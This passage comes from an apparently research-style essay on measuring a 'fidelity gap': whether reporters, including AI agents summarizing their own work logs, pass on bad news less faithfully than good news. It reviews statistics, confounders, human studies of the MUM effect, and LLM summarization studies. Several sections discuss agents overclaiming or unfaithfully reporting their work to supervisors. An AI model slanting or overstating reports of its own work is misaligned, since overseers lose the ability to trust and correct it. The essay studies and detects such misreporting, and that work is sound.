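If the findings go through four layers at these rates, 45 percent of the favorable ones (0.82⁴) and 24 percent of the adverse ones (0.70⁴) survive. Favorable findings are 1.2 times as likely as adverse ones to survive one layer and nearly twice as likely to survive all four. The calculation assumes that every layer loses the same share, which may be too pessimistic. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a short news article with 26 marked facts through 100 successive calls to a language model. About a third of the facts survived, and nearly all the loss came in the first 20 calls. A constant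 loss rate that left a third of the facts after 100 calls would have left about 80 percent after 20.

The operator then has to compare this gap with the baseline gap. Suppose a reporter with no stake keeps 80 percent of the favorable findings and 74 percent of the adverse ones. The baseline gap is then 6 points, and the agent's 12-point gap exceeds it by 6 points. This excess combines the sampling errors of four retention rates, so its standard error is about 6 points and its interval runs from about −6 to 18. The data clearly establish that the agent has a gap, but they can't show whether it is larger than that of a reporter with no stake.

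The number of findings needed for a reasonable chance of detecting an excess e is, for each of the four cells (two reporters, two kinds of news),

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells] / e²

where p is a cell's retention rate and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning that the study would detect a real excess of this size four times in five. With e = 0.06 this gives about 1,550 findings per cell, or some 6,200 in all. Detecting the original 12-point gap at the same power takes only about 195 per cell. The excess needs eight times as many because it is half as large, which quadruples the number, and has twice the variance, which doubles it again.

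These figures assume that the outcomes for different findings are independent, but in real reports they aren't. A hurried writer drops many findings at once. If each report contributes ten findings to a cell and their outcomes correlate at just 0.05, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 2,250. A tight length limit has the opposite effect, because keeping one finding pushes out another. It is safest to calculate the interval by resampling whole reports, as Fox and colleagues did with whole consultations.

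Having both reporters summarize the same logs can save a lot of work. Some findings are easier to keep than others, whoever writes the summary, and comparing the two reporters finding by finding cancels that variation. If their outcomes on the same finding correlate at 0.5, the required sample size falls by half, to about 775.

### What else can produce a gap

A reporter that ignores whether findings are favorable or adverse can still produce exactly the rates in the table. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of short findings and 60 percent of long ones. If 73 percent of the favorable findings are short but only a third of the adverse ones are, it keeps 82 percent of the favorable findings and 70 percent of the adverse ones. Such a difference in length is quite plausible for the logistics log, in which "All drivers hold current licenses" takes five words and the sentence about water filters takes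 19.

Length also affects the scoring. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined whether news summaries put an interpretive slant on events. Texts labeled as slanted averaged 147 words, compared with 83 for the others. The correlation between length and slant was weak (0.19), but a reporter that writes longer reports could still look more slanted simply because of their length. Belem and colleagues compared texts of matched length and found that length did not fully explain the changes in certainty.

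Position matters because many summarizers favor the beginning of a text. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) split each source into thirds and compared the summary with each third. For four older models, 4 to 8 percent of summaries were markedly closer to the beginning than to the middle. Shuffling the log, as in the logistics example, removes this effect.

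Bad news is also often rarer than good news, both in the log and in the model's training text. As the rate-distortion example showed, an honest reporter with little space does best by assuming the common case. *LABEL* (2026) reports that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, although the official US drug label does not, and that language models follow the general prose. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it is only indirect evidence about reports, but a model might well keep familiar kinds of statements more readily than unfamiliar ones.

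Hedged wording is a confounder when bad news starts as a suspicion. "The pump may be failing" is a typical early entry, while "the pump passed inspection" needs no hedge. In the 100-call chains, half the hedged phrases disappeared within about one call, while the name of the city survived in every run. A reporter that drops uncertain statements will drop a lot of early bad news, but one that drops only the word "may" makes the same news sound worse, which lowers the apparent slant.

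Importance usually has the opposite effect from the other four, since an honest reporter gives serious problems more space than routine successes. If the adverse findings in a log matter more than the favorable ones, a report that retains both at the same rate can still be slanted. Lin and colleagues therefore score importance and coverage separately, using a model trained on thousands of clinicians' summaries to predict which sentences clinicians tend to include. But if those clinicians played down certain kinds of bad news, the model has learned to treat them as unimportant.

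Matching on all five properties at once leaves few findings to compare. An alternative is to subtract the baseline gap, since a disinterested reporter faces the same lengths, positions and hedges. This removes their effects to the extent that both reporters respond to them alike. Different models may respond differently, so the best baseline is the same model without the stake.

### Shrinking toward the middle

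A drop in the severity of bad news can be part of a general shift toward blander wording. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners and weight that stated the same facts with different degrees of confidence, and sent each through a chain of 100 calls. On a scale from 0 (very hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so confidence rose in some and fell in others.

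The same thing can happen to good and bad news. On a scale from −10 for a disaster to +10 for a triumph, a log might contain one finding at −8 and another at +8.

| | Good news, +8 in the log | Bad news, −8 in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter that shrinks everything by a quarter | +6 | −6 |
| Reporter that slants | +8 | −6 |

Both reporters turn a −8 into a −6, so an operator who checks only the bad news cannot tell them apart. The first reporter also lowers the good finding by two points, so its changes average zero over the two findings, while the second leaves the good finding unchanged, which makes its report one point too positive on average.

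Comparing the fidelity of good and bad news requires findings equally far from the middle of the scale. If the worst news in the log is at −8 and the best is only at +4, shrinking both by a quarter moves the bad news by two points and the good news by one, which looks like a slant. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's data, the most assertive texts lost 2.3 points on average and the most hedged ones gained 1.7. They interpreted this as a heavier penalty on overconfidence, but the assertive texts also started farther from 4.4, so equal shrinking would have produced a difference like that.

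A text already at the top of the scale can only move down. Belem and colleagues dealt with this related problem by sorting their sources by initial certainty, taking equal numbers of low and high ones, and comparing how often models raised the low ones with how often they lowered the high ones. Four of the five models still favored one direction, which the ends of the scale could not explain. An operator can do the same with severity, or plot reported severity against logged severity. Shrinking all news toward zero flattens the line on both sides of zero, while a slant flattens it only on the adverse side.

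### The same log with the outcome reversed

Matching compares different findings and hopes that they are alike. A direction-swapped source avoids this by stating the same finding twice, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one:

> The refrigerator held its temperature and all 400 vaccine doses are usable.
>
> The refrigerator lost its temperature and all 400 vaccine doses are spoiled.

The two sentences have the same subject, almost the same length and the same place in the log. The operator runs the reporter once with each version of the log and checks whether each report mentions the refrigerator. Flipping a coin to decide whether each finding is good or bad is better than making a log all good or all bad, because a log full of bad news also changes how rare bad news is.

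Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used this design to compare summaries of men's and women's needs. Rickman took the records of older people in the care of a London local authority and had a model rewrite each text with the person's gender reversed. Texts that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, were unsuitable. An automatic check then removed every pair whose versions differed in the number of sentences or in the number of non-gendered words per sentence, which left 617 pairs. Four models summarized both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

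Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in the themes or words of its summaries. Google's Gemma used 15,065 terms for physical health in summaries about men and 14,391 in those about women, although the sources differed only in gender. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications", which is softening in the sense used here.

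The model could also have produced this kind of difference by inventing illnesses for men. Rickman searched the sources and summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented ones in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the difference came mostly from omissions in the women's summaries. The study shows that swapping sources can reveal a slant of less than 5 percent in word counts, given enough summaries. However, it swapped the subject's gender, and an outcome is harder to reverse cleanly.

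*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) sets out rules for a valid swap that also work for outcomes. The new statement must change the fact, not just the wording, while keeping the same type of information and sentence form and staying grammatical and plausible in context. One swap in the paper changes "nearly three quarters" of schools performing well to "nearly two thirds".

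Even a perfect swap leaves two of the confounders, importance and rarity, in place. Spoiled vaccine matters more than usable vaccine, and refrigerators fail less often than they work, so an honest reporter should mention the failure more often. The expected gap for such a pair is therefore negative. Raters can grade the importance of each version separately, and the operator can prefer pairs of outcomes that matter about equally, such as a shipment that arrives three days early or three days late. For other pairs, the disinterested reporter has to read the swapped logs as well.

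Swapping also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that of 200 swapped findings, the agent keeps 130 in both versions, 34 only when the news is good, 10 only when it is bad, and 26 in neither. The retention rates are again 82 percent for good news and 70 percent for bad, but only the 44 findings kept in only one version contribute to the gap of (34 − 10)/200 = 12 points. The interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 18 points, which is narrower than the 4 to 20 points in the unpaired comparison.

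### Letting a model do the scoring

Few operators can pay people to score 6,200 findings, so a language model will do most of the scoring. Models do this poorly when simply asked to read the log and the report and say what is missing. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that differed in one planted error and asked eight versions of a model judge to score each note. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in 50 to 63 percent, where chance would give 50. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems specific to the models.

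*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports the same weakness outside medicine. A model reviewed answer keys with planted mistakes, using the full list of 15 candidate words and a mechanical rule for which ones belonged. It scored 0.28 above chance at catching words that did not belong and 0.04 above chance at recovering words that had been removed.

Fox and colleagues improved the detection of omissions by making the model list the facts in the transcript and then decide, for each one, whether the note contained it. The list accounted for about a third of the improvement and the separate decisions for the rest. Rewording the prompt and taking votes among judges did not help. The score sheet described above already has this form. Even so, the better of their two methods caught only 37 percent of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6 percent, and neither worked when the missing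 statement appeared in other words elsewhere in the note.

Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary contains a fact without asking a model for a verdict. They keep the summary fixed, change the fact in the source, and measure how far this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall more if the summary contains the fact. In 80 matched pairs, the method correctly identified which summary omitted the fact 76 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. But merely rephrasing the fact also lowered the probability, and correcting for this reduced the figure to between 59 and 62 percent, which is accurate enough to support a human scorer but not to replace one.

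Scoring errors shrink the measured gap if the judge overlooks omissions equally often for both kinds of news. A judge that marks 30 percent of dropped findings as present raises the rates from 82 and 70 percent to 87 and 79, which reduces the gap from 12 points to about 8. Errors that are more common for one kind of news are worse because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a reporter keeps 80 percent of both kinds, and the judge misses 2 percent of the surviving good news but 10 percent of the surviving bad news, which reporters tend to reword more. The measured gap is then about 6 points, as large as the whole excess in the worked example.

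Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for judge error with a sample of 320 summaries that an expert had also labeled. The expert agreed with 77.8 percent of the judges' "framed" labels and considered 16.3 percent of the summaries they had labeled "not framed" to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore counted each "framed" label as 0.778 of a framed summary and each "not framed" label as 0.163. These weights depend on how common framing is in the sample, so using the same pair for 27 summarizers makes their estimated rates too similar. To measure a fidelity gap, the operator should estimate the weights separately for each reporter and each kind of news.

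Researchers can also use a swapped source to test a measuring tool before relying on it. Rickman ran three tone-rating programs on the original and gender-swapped records, and discarded one because it rated identical care needs differently for men and women. The other two hardly agreed (correlation 0.09), so tone is a poor substitute for scoring each finding separately.

### Why counting overstatement is not enough

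Many tests of agents' reports count only errors that make the work look better. Suppose one agent overstates 20 of its 100 results and understates another 20, while a second overstates 20 and understates 2. Both have an overstatement rate of 20 percent, so a test must also count understatements to show that the first agent is careless and the second is slanted.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that asks agents to review a set of files and compares each report with the files the agent opened. An agent that skipped files may admit it, not mention it or claim a full review. The benchmark has no category for an agent that opened every file but reported opening only some. It is useful for measuring how often a supervisor gets false reassurance, but it cannot show whether an agent's errors favor the agent.

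*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that counts any claim as unfaithful if the record contradicts or fails to support it. A false report of failure would count, but the overall rate does not separate it from a false report of success. The paper also sorts a different set of false claims by type, and most of them overstated success. However, that set contains only claims that a user challenged and the agent then conceded, and users probably have more reason to challenge a false success than a false failure.

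Scoring reports for both understatement and overstatement can change the conclusion. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compared science news with the papers it covers and found that journalists tend to understate the certainty and strength of findings from abstracts and overstate them for findings from limitations sections. Counting only exaggerations would have missed the understatement.

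Comparing how often good and bad news is toned down requires dividing each count by the number of good or bad items in the source. Alessa and colleagues recorded how the tone of Amazon product reviews changed when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized them. In 7.4 percent of all cases a positive review became a neutral summary, and in 3.9 percent a negative review did. These figures don't show that the model tones down praise more than criticism, because there may have been more positive reviews to begin with. If, say, 70 percent of the reviews were positive and 20 percent negative, the model neutralized 11 percent of the positive reviews and almost 20 percent of the negative ones.

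## Do people pass on good and bad news equally?

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser measured something close to a fidelity gap in people, using a message too short to need shortening. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes the experiment. Participants thought they were there to compare deodorants. While they worked, they heard that a Glenn Lester should call home immediately because there was very good news or, for the other group, very bad news. Then Lester, who was working for the experimenters, walked in.

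Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984) report in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* that 35 of 36 participants mentioned the call. Of those who had heard that the news was good, 82 percent told Lester so. Only 26 percent of those who had heard that it was bad did the same, a gap of 56 percentage points, even after Lester asked whether they knew anything else. The percentages fit 14 people out of 17 and 5 out of 19. With groups that small, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 29 to 83 points, so participants clearly passed on good news more often, though how much more is uncertain.

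Rosen and Tesser called it the MUM effect, short for keeping mum about undesirable messages. Most innocent explanations don't fit. The message was one sentence, so it didn't need to be compressed, and participants in both groups were confident that they had understood it and felt equally responsible for passing it on. They had not caused the news and had nothing material to lose from it. Most of them apparently left out the bad part just to avoid an awkward moment.

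In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and Conlee tested whether people's willingness to pass on news depends on who is listening. A participant sat in a waiting room with two people, one of whom was expecting news. After both left, an experimenter gave the participant the message, and one of the two came back. When the person expecting news returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other person returned, 85 percent of participants explained that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. Head and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to pass on bad news only when it affects the listener.

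This nearly meets the definition of motivated distortion, because how much bad news was lost depended on what the reporter stood to gain or suffer. But changing the listener changes several things at once, including whose feelings are at risk, who might blame the messenger and whom the news concerns. The finding is also directly relevant to reports to a supervisor, since a failed delivery or a late project is usually bad news for the supervisor.

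### Sparing the reader or protecting the messenger

People might keep quiet about bad news because they don't want to upset the listener or because they don't want the listener to think badly of them. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) describes an experiment by Bond and Anderson that tried to separate these motives. Participants gave a test-taker the result of what seemed to be an intelligence test, and some believed that the test-taker could see them. Those who had to report a failure and thought they were visible waited longest before speaking. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Someone who hesitates out of sympathy should hesitate even when unseen, so Bond and Anderson concluded that the delay was a display to avoid seeming callous.

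Messengers have some reason to worry about the listener's opinion of them. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which people imagined getting a biopsy result from one nurse while another was there to book the next appointment. When the result was bad, they liked the nurse who delivered it less, but they did not like the other nurse any less.

Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, reached the opposite conclusion from Bond and Anderson. Students imagined accidentally seeing a close friend's exam score and then having the friend ask about it. Their reluctance to share the score, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. It did not depend on whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better (a standardized coefficient of 0.79) than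 fear of blame did (0.12).

I would not put much weight on the 0.79.

The analysis pooled students who had good news with students who had bad news, and only the second group had reason to fear hurting the friend. So the answers would correlate closely with reluctance even if sympathy weren't the cause. Bond and Anderson also suspected that people who explain their own silence like to present themselves as caring.

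Behavior outside the laboratory gives better evidence that fear of the reader's reaction does not fully explain why people hold back bad news. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities and counted how many came back. People returned fewer cards with bad news than with good news, although the addressee could not have known who had found the card. The difference appeared only for important messages, and not in Madrid.

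People may also delay bad news simply because it is harder to put into words. Dibble, Wisner and colleagues (2015), in *Hesitation to Share Bad News*, gave some senders a script and let others use their own words. Their two experiments supported the view that the delay serves a social function.

People who do pass on bad news often soften it. Dibble's 2008 dissertation analyzed videotaped conversations in which one student told another her score on a supposed test of social perception. The scores were fake, either 6 or 17 out of 20. The students giving the scores questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. A checker who looked only for the score would count it as passed on, even though the sender had also given the listener a reason to ignore it.

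In a further experiment with 114 participants, Dibble added an average score to the high and low ones. Delay and reluctance rose roughly linearly as scores went from high to average to low. People were slower to share bad news than neutral news, and quicker to share good news. A fidelity gap compares only good and bad news, so it can't separate these two tendencies. An operator who wants to know whether an agent hides failures or advertises successes needs to score neutral findings as well.

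### When people do speak up

A duty to report seems to reduce the effect. In their own experiment, Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to pass budget decisions down to supervisors. The students chose face-to-face meetings for bad news significantly more often than memos or phone calls, although the researchers had expected them to use memos to avoid delivering it in person. Unlike Rosen and Tesser's participants, the students were explicitly told to deliver the message.

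*Bad News Transmission as a Function of the Definitiveness of Consequences* (Weenig, Groenenboom and Wilke, 2001) reports three experiments in which duty played a similar role. People passed on bad news more often when its consequences were still uncertain, and more often to a friend than to a stranger. Differences in how morally responsible they felt for telling the recipient largely explained both effects. Neither factor changed how often they passed on good news. If this carries over to work, people may be more willing to report that water filters could run out than that they have run out, which would be useful because the reader can still act on a warning.

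The medium also affects how honestly people phrase the news. In *Straight Talk*, Sussman and Sproull (1999) had 117 participants give a supposed student good or bad news by computer, by telephone or in person. Participants distorted bad news less by computer than by telephone or in person, while the medium made no difference to good news. Because the content was the same in each case, this is another directional loss that depends on the circumstances in which people deliver the news.

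Bad news can also arrive sooner but less accurately. In a 1979 experiment by Cynthia Fisher, people playing supervisors gave feedback to poor performers sooner than to good ones, which looks like the reverse of the MUM effect. But they also made negative feedback more positive. A test that measured only how quickly they gave bad news would have missed this distortion.

### Bad news on its way up

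Most of these experiments involved strangers or friends with little at stake, but an employee who reports to a boss may have pay, promotion or a job to think about. Athanassiades treated the distortion of upward communication as a way for subordinates to pursue their own goals, and in a 1973 study related it to their needs. That link is consistent with motivated distortion, but people with different needs may also hold different jobs and have different news to report.

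*The Intentional Distortion of Information in Organizational Communication* (O'Reilly, 1978) used laboratory experiments and surveys of working people to study the effects of the sender's trust in the receiver, the receiver's influence over the sender, and the direction of the message in the hierarchy. Senders who distrusted the receiver suppressed more information, especially if it reflected badly on themselves. The experiments matter most here because an experimenter can assign trust and power at random. In a survey, distrust might have led people to hide bad news, but a history of bad news might equally have caused the distrust.

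Fulk and Mani's 1986 study has the same weakness. According to The Decision Lab, it surveyed more than 300 employees at eight levels of a public utility about how they themselves passed information up. Employees who trusted their supervisors and found them supportive reported less distortion, and those who were unsure of their role reported more. A second weakness is that the study counted even honest summarizing as distortion, so a supervisor whose staff wrote short but fair reports would score badly.

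Results from other surveys are mixed. *Critical upward feedback in organisations* studied 146 staff of a health care organization and found that informal feedback to senior managers was mostly absent and, where it occurred, inaccurately positive. In a survey of senior civilian employees of the US Army, *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations* found no conclusive link between the inclination to distort bad news and four personal variables, including the quality of the relationship with the superior. So the influence of trust, which seems fairly clear in O'Reilly's work, does not appear in every survey.

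### What project managers admit

Software projects are useful for studying slanted reports because their failures eventually become public. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes the US health insurance website HealthCare.gov, which barely worked when it opened in October 2013. Some lawmakers said Congress had heard as late as September that the project was on track. An outside consulting firm had given a clear warning in March, and some high-ranking White House officials were briefed on it in April. These events do not show why the warning went no further.

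The earlier estimate that about 60 percent of status reports are biased comes from the answers of 56 project managers in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007). According to their answers, the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Out of 100 reports, a little over 40 would make the project look better than the manager believed it to be, a little under 20 would make it look worse, and about 40 would be unbiased.

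Motivated distortion does not always favor good news. A manager may gain from a pessimistic report, for instance by lowering expectations or making a case for more staff. An operator looking for distortion therefore has to ask which kind of slant would benefit the reporter. Someone who counted only the average slant would subtract the 20 from the 40 and conclude that the reports were fairly honest. The figures also depend on managers' own accounts, and few managers would want to admit to distorting reports, so the true rate may well be higher.

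In a larger survey, one of the studies behind the MIT Sloan article, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009) asked 561 project managers about their reports to executives. The executive's power, the manager's trust in the executive and the quality of the executive's communication all directly influenced selective reporting. Optimistic slanting lowered the quality of reporting, and better reporting went with better project performance. A survey taken at one time can't establish that distrust leads to slanted reports and then to failed projects, because a failing project could also strain the relationship and give the manager more to hide.

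### Reading concealment from share prices

Researchers seldom have a record of what a company's managers knew and when, so Kothari, Shu and Wysocki looked for signs of withholding in share prices (*Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, 2009). They compared how strongly prices reacted to good and bad news in announcements of dividend changes and in managers' earnings forecasts.

Kothari and colleagues found that share prices react more to announcements of bad news than of good news, and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. To see how delay would produce this pattern, suppose a company has one piece of news that makes its shares worth 10 percent more and another that makes them worth 10 percent less. Its managers let the good news leak early, so the price has already risen 7 percent by the day of the announcement and rises only about 3 percent more. They withhold the bad news until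 they have to release it, so the whole 10 percent drop comes on the day they announce it.

Several other processes could produce the same pattern:

- **Unequal news.** If companies raise dividends in small steps but cut them only in a crisis, a typical cut is simply bigger news than a typical rise.
- **Unequal belief.** Investors may trust bad news more because managers have little reason to invent it. If they believe a bad forecast fully and discount a good one by 40 percent, the price falls by 10 percent and rises by 6, even if the managers released both at once.
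- **Added uncertainty.** A surprise of either kind can make the shares look riskier and so lower their price. If this costs 2 points each time, the reactions are +8 and −12.
- **Slower confirmation.** Managers may need longer to make sure that a loss is real. The delay is then genuine, but it isn't motivated.

The case for a motive is stronger if the difference is larger among managers who have more to lose from bad news. Even so, the method can at best show that bad news tends to come late across many firms, not that a particular manager held something back.

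### Retelling from memory

In another line of research, people pass on bad news more than good news. The evidence comes from transmission-chain experiments, in which one person reads a story and retells it from memory, the next person retells that version, and so on. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, cites work by Bebbington and colleagues in which people who read a story with both positive and negative elements were more likely to remember and pass on the negative ones.

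In Acerbi's own experiment, 1,080 participants passed stories along chains of three people. Each story was five or six sentences long and came in two versions that differed in one detail. Stories with a negative or threatening detail kept more of their information than the neutral versions, but a disgusting detail made no difference. There was no positive version, so the experiment cannot show that bad news survives retelling better than good news. Acerbi also scored the whole story, so the higher scores may partly reflect a striking detail helping people remember the sentences around it.

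The two lines of research differ in more than the incentive. Rosen and Tesser's participants had one sentence to remember, could keep part of it to themselves and faced a person the news would hurt. People in a transmission chain had to remember a whole story, had to pass it on and wrote for a stranger it did not concern. Any of these differences might have reversed which kind of news was lost.

In a second experiment, Acerbi removed the need for memory by asking 1,200 other people whether they would share the same stories on social media. They were still more willing to share the negative story than the neutral one, both anonymously and with friends, but the threatening story lost its advantage. Memory therefore can't be the only reason negative content gets passed on more. It may matter more that the listener isn't the victim, which would fit the 85 percent who told the bystander in the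 waiting room. The waiting-room experiment is still better evidence on this point because it changed the listener and kept the message the same.

If people with no stake in a report tend to pass on more bad news than good, the baseline for human reports would favor bad news too. For example, if they keep 60 percent of the good news in a log and 70 percent of the bad, an employee who keeps 65 percent of each looks balanced but favors good news by 10 percentage points relative to the baseline.

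### Sixteen medical papers, shortened five times

People can also lose the most important part of a text without wanting to hide it. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) took the roughly 2,000-character abstracts of 16 widely discussed medical papers. A paid worker shortened an abstract to 1,000 characters, another shortened the result to 500, and so on down to 64. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the original. Because the length limits matched, any difference between the two kinds of summary came from the repeated rewriting.

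At a given length, the chains represented the paper's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct summaries. Less important facts were preserved better. Among the facts that survived intact in the 64-character chain summaries, 29 percent were about who took part in the study and 4 percent were conclusions. In the direct summaries, the figures were 14 and 13 percent.

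One of the abstracts was about a study in which coffee drinkers died at a higher rate, but the association reversed once the researchers allowed for smoking and other factors. In one chain, this qualification became harder to follow as the summaries got shorter, and the final version contradicted the paper's conclusion.

Workers who started from the best of the eight previous summaries generally preserved facts at least as well as workers who started from the original abstract, perhaps because a short plain text is easier to summarize than a long technical one. The main exceptions were the conclusion and the treatment or exposure under study. Workers who knew more about the topic lost fewer facts when they summarized the original, but not significantly fewer when they summarized someone else's summary.

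Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not class the facts as good or bad news, so their data cannot show whether one is passed on more faithfully than the other. The data do weaken the common suspicion that a reporter who leaves out the most important fact must have meant to. If a serious problem disappears from a chain of reports, a supervisor could ask someone who has not seen the reports to summarize the original log at the same length. If the new summary includes the problem, the length limit did not cause the omission, but careless rewriting still could have.

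## Do language models favor good or bad news when they have no stake?

A language model gains nothing by making a stranger's text sound better or worse in a summary. Such summaries therefore indicate how much information a model loses, and whether the loss favors good or bad news, when it isn't reporting on its own work.

Language models leave out a lot of information when they summarize. In a test from November 2026, Lin and colleagues had two clinicians check the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 model-written hospital summaries. Both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the summaries, and they agreed on an average of 2.8 per summary. The researchers did not sort the omissions into good and bad news.

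Most studies that examine whether models favor good or bad news measure tone instead of counting findings. A calm summary of a furious article about a bridge collapse may keep every fact, so a change in tone is better evidence of softening than of omission.

### Calmer news, with exceptions

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summary features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They had each browser summarize the same 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets, for a total of 41,331 summaries. A classifier labeled each article and summary as negative or not, and GPT-5.2 rated anger and fear.

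| | Articles with this tone whose summaries had less of it | Articles without it whose summaries had some |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Labeling errors can't explain the drop in negativity. The classifier matched human labels only 85 percent of the time, but almost half of the original articles were negative, so random errors would have switched about as many texts from negative to non-negative as the reverse. The fear ratings matched human labels only 74 percent of the time, so some of the fear that the summaries seem to add may come from labeling errors.

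Some of the added negativity is real, though. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries did in all three browsers, and 159 neutral articles whose summaries were all negative. The summaries seldom invented anything. Most condensed criticism into short, direct claims and dropped the hedges and mitigating context. One article covered a promised government payment in 20 paragraphs, with quotes from both sides and detailed arithmetic, but its summaries opened with the claim that the payment almost certainly would not happen. Another article began with a fire that was under control and then described how it started. Its summaries put the events in chronological order, so they opened with a fire breaking out.

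The results also varied by subject. Summaries of articles on religion reduced fear in 36 percent of cases where the article expressed some, and added it in 6 percent of cases where the article expressed none. For immigration, the figures were 17 and 22 percent, although that difference could be due to chance.

The same summaries also allow a rough comparison of praise and criticism. GPT-5.2 labeled each text's stance toward the two main US parties. The summaries preserved the stance of 59 percent of the articles that favored Republicans and 77 percent of those that opposed them. For Democrats, the figures were 65 and 67 percent. If each stance counts as one finding, the fidelity gap is about −19 points for Republicans and −2 for Democrats. The Republican gap ranged from −11 points in Comet to −29 in Edge. Criticism therefore survived at least as well as praise, even though the overall tone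 became less negative.

These gaps may come more from the articles than from the browsers. When Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their summaries, they found that praise often consisted of positive framing and one-sided quotation, which are easily lost in a summary, while criticism was more often the substance of the article. A fair comparison would need praise and criticism of equal substance, just as an operator has to match favorable and adverse findings in a log.

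### Deaths missing from life stories

Models summarize other material too cheerfully. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026), three small open models (two versions of Llama 3, plus Qwen 2.5) summarized 154 interviews in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. Three psychology researchers then read eight of the interviews in full and commented on the summaries.

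The psychologists consistently noted that the models left out or glossed over grave events. Summaries of one interview repeatedly omitted a brother's death, and another summary mentioned a father's murder only in passing. One woman talked at length about being molested as a child, but her summary did not mention it. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that the models framed events too positively, and suggest that safety training may explain why they left out abuse.

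No one in this study counted how many good and bad events the summaries kept. Subbiah and colleagues also asked the psychologists directly about omissions, but discarded the answers because the psychologists wrongly assumed that the summaries covered the entire interviews. They removed the written comments based on the same mistake and still found the pattern. It did not hold in every summary. One omitted a man's early success at school and stated that his whole life had revolved around addiction.

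Much of the cheerfulness may have come from the instruction, which was to focus on how the person finds meaning in life and to list the person's core values. "Resilience" and "personal growth" were among the most common values in the results, as one might expect from almost any writer given that request. An agent asked for "progress and achievements" could leave out a spoiled vaccine shipment for the same reason.

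### One hundred retellings

Although a single summary can shift the tone, repeated summaries did not push it steadily in one direction in the 100-call chains that Ghafouri and Ferrara ran with Gemini 3.0 Flash in February 2026. Besides the tests of facts and certainty described earlier, they passed social media posts about a new job through the chains and had a model rate how positive each version was, from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

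In one experiment with strongly emotional posts, joy fell from 7.0 to 6.8 over the chain and hope from 7.0 to 6.75, while anger rose from 1.3 to 2.2 and disgust from 1.0 to 4.1. All the posts started near an end of the scale and could only move toward the middle, but the negative ones moved much further. An operator would conclude that the model softens bad news and leaves good news alone.

In the other experiment, five mostly positive posts differed in how intensely the writer expressed emotion. All five became less positive, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. The largest drop, from 5.9 to 3.0, was in a post that used both "thrilled" and "terrified", and the model may have kept the mood of "terrified" better than that of "thrilled". Both experiments used the same model, instruction and event. An operator who had seen only this experiment would conclude that the model tones down good news.

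The chains kept almost equal shares of the key ideas on each side when the texts argued for and against a policy. Ghafouri and Ferrara used debates about apartment buildings and a controversial campus speaker, each with two arguments on each side. After 100 calls, 19 percent of the key ideas in the supporting arguments and 20 percent of those in the opposing arguments remained.

The study also tested how people responded to the retold texts, with about 200 participants for each kind of material. Readers found the retold texts on artificial sweeteners more credible than the originals, with ratings on a seven-point scale rising from 3.8 to 4.4 for a hedged text and from 3.4 to 4.3 for an assertive one. On four factual questions about a news article on library renovations, readers of the original averaged 81 percent correct, and readers of the retold version averaged 42 percent. Only 2 percent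 of those who read the retold version knew how many jobs the project would create, and 1 percent knew which councilman had opposed it, so the chain of retellings had removed both favorable and unfavorable details.

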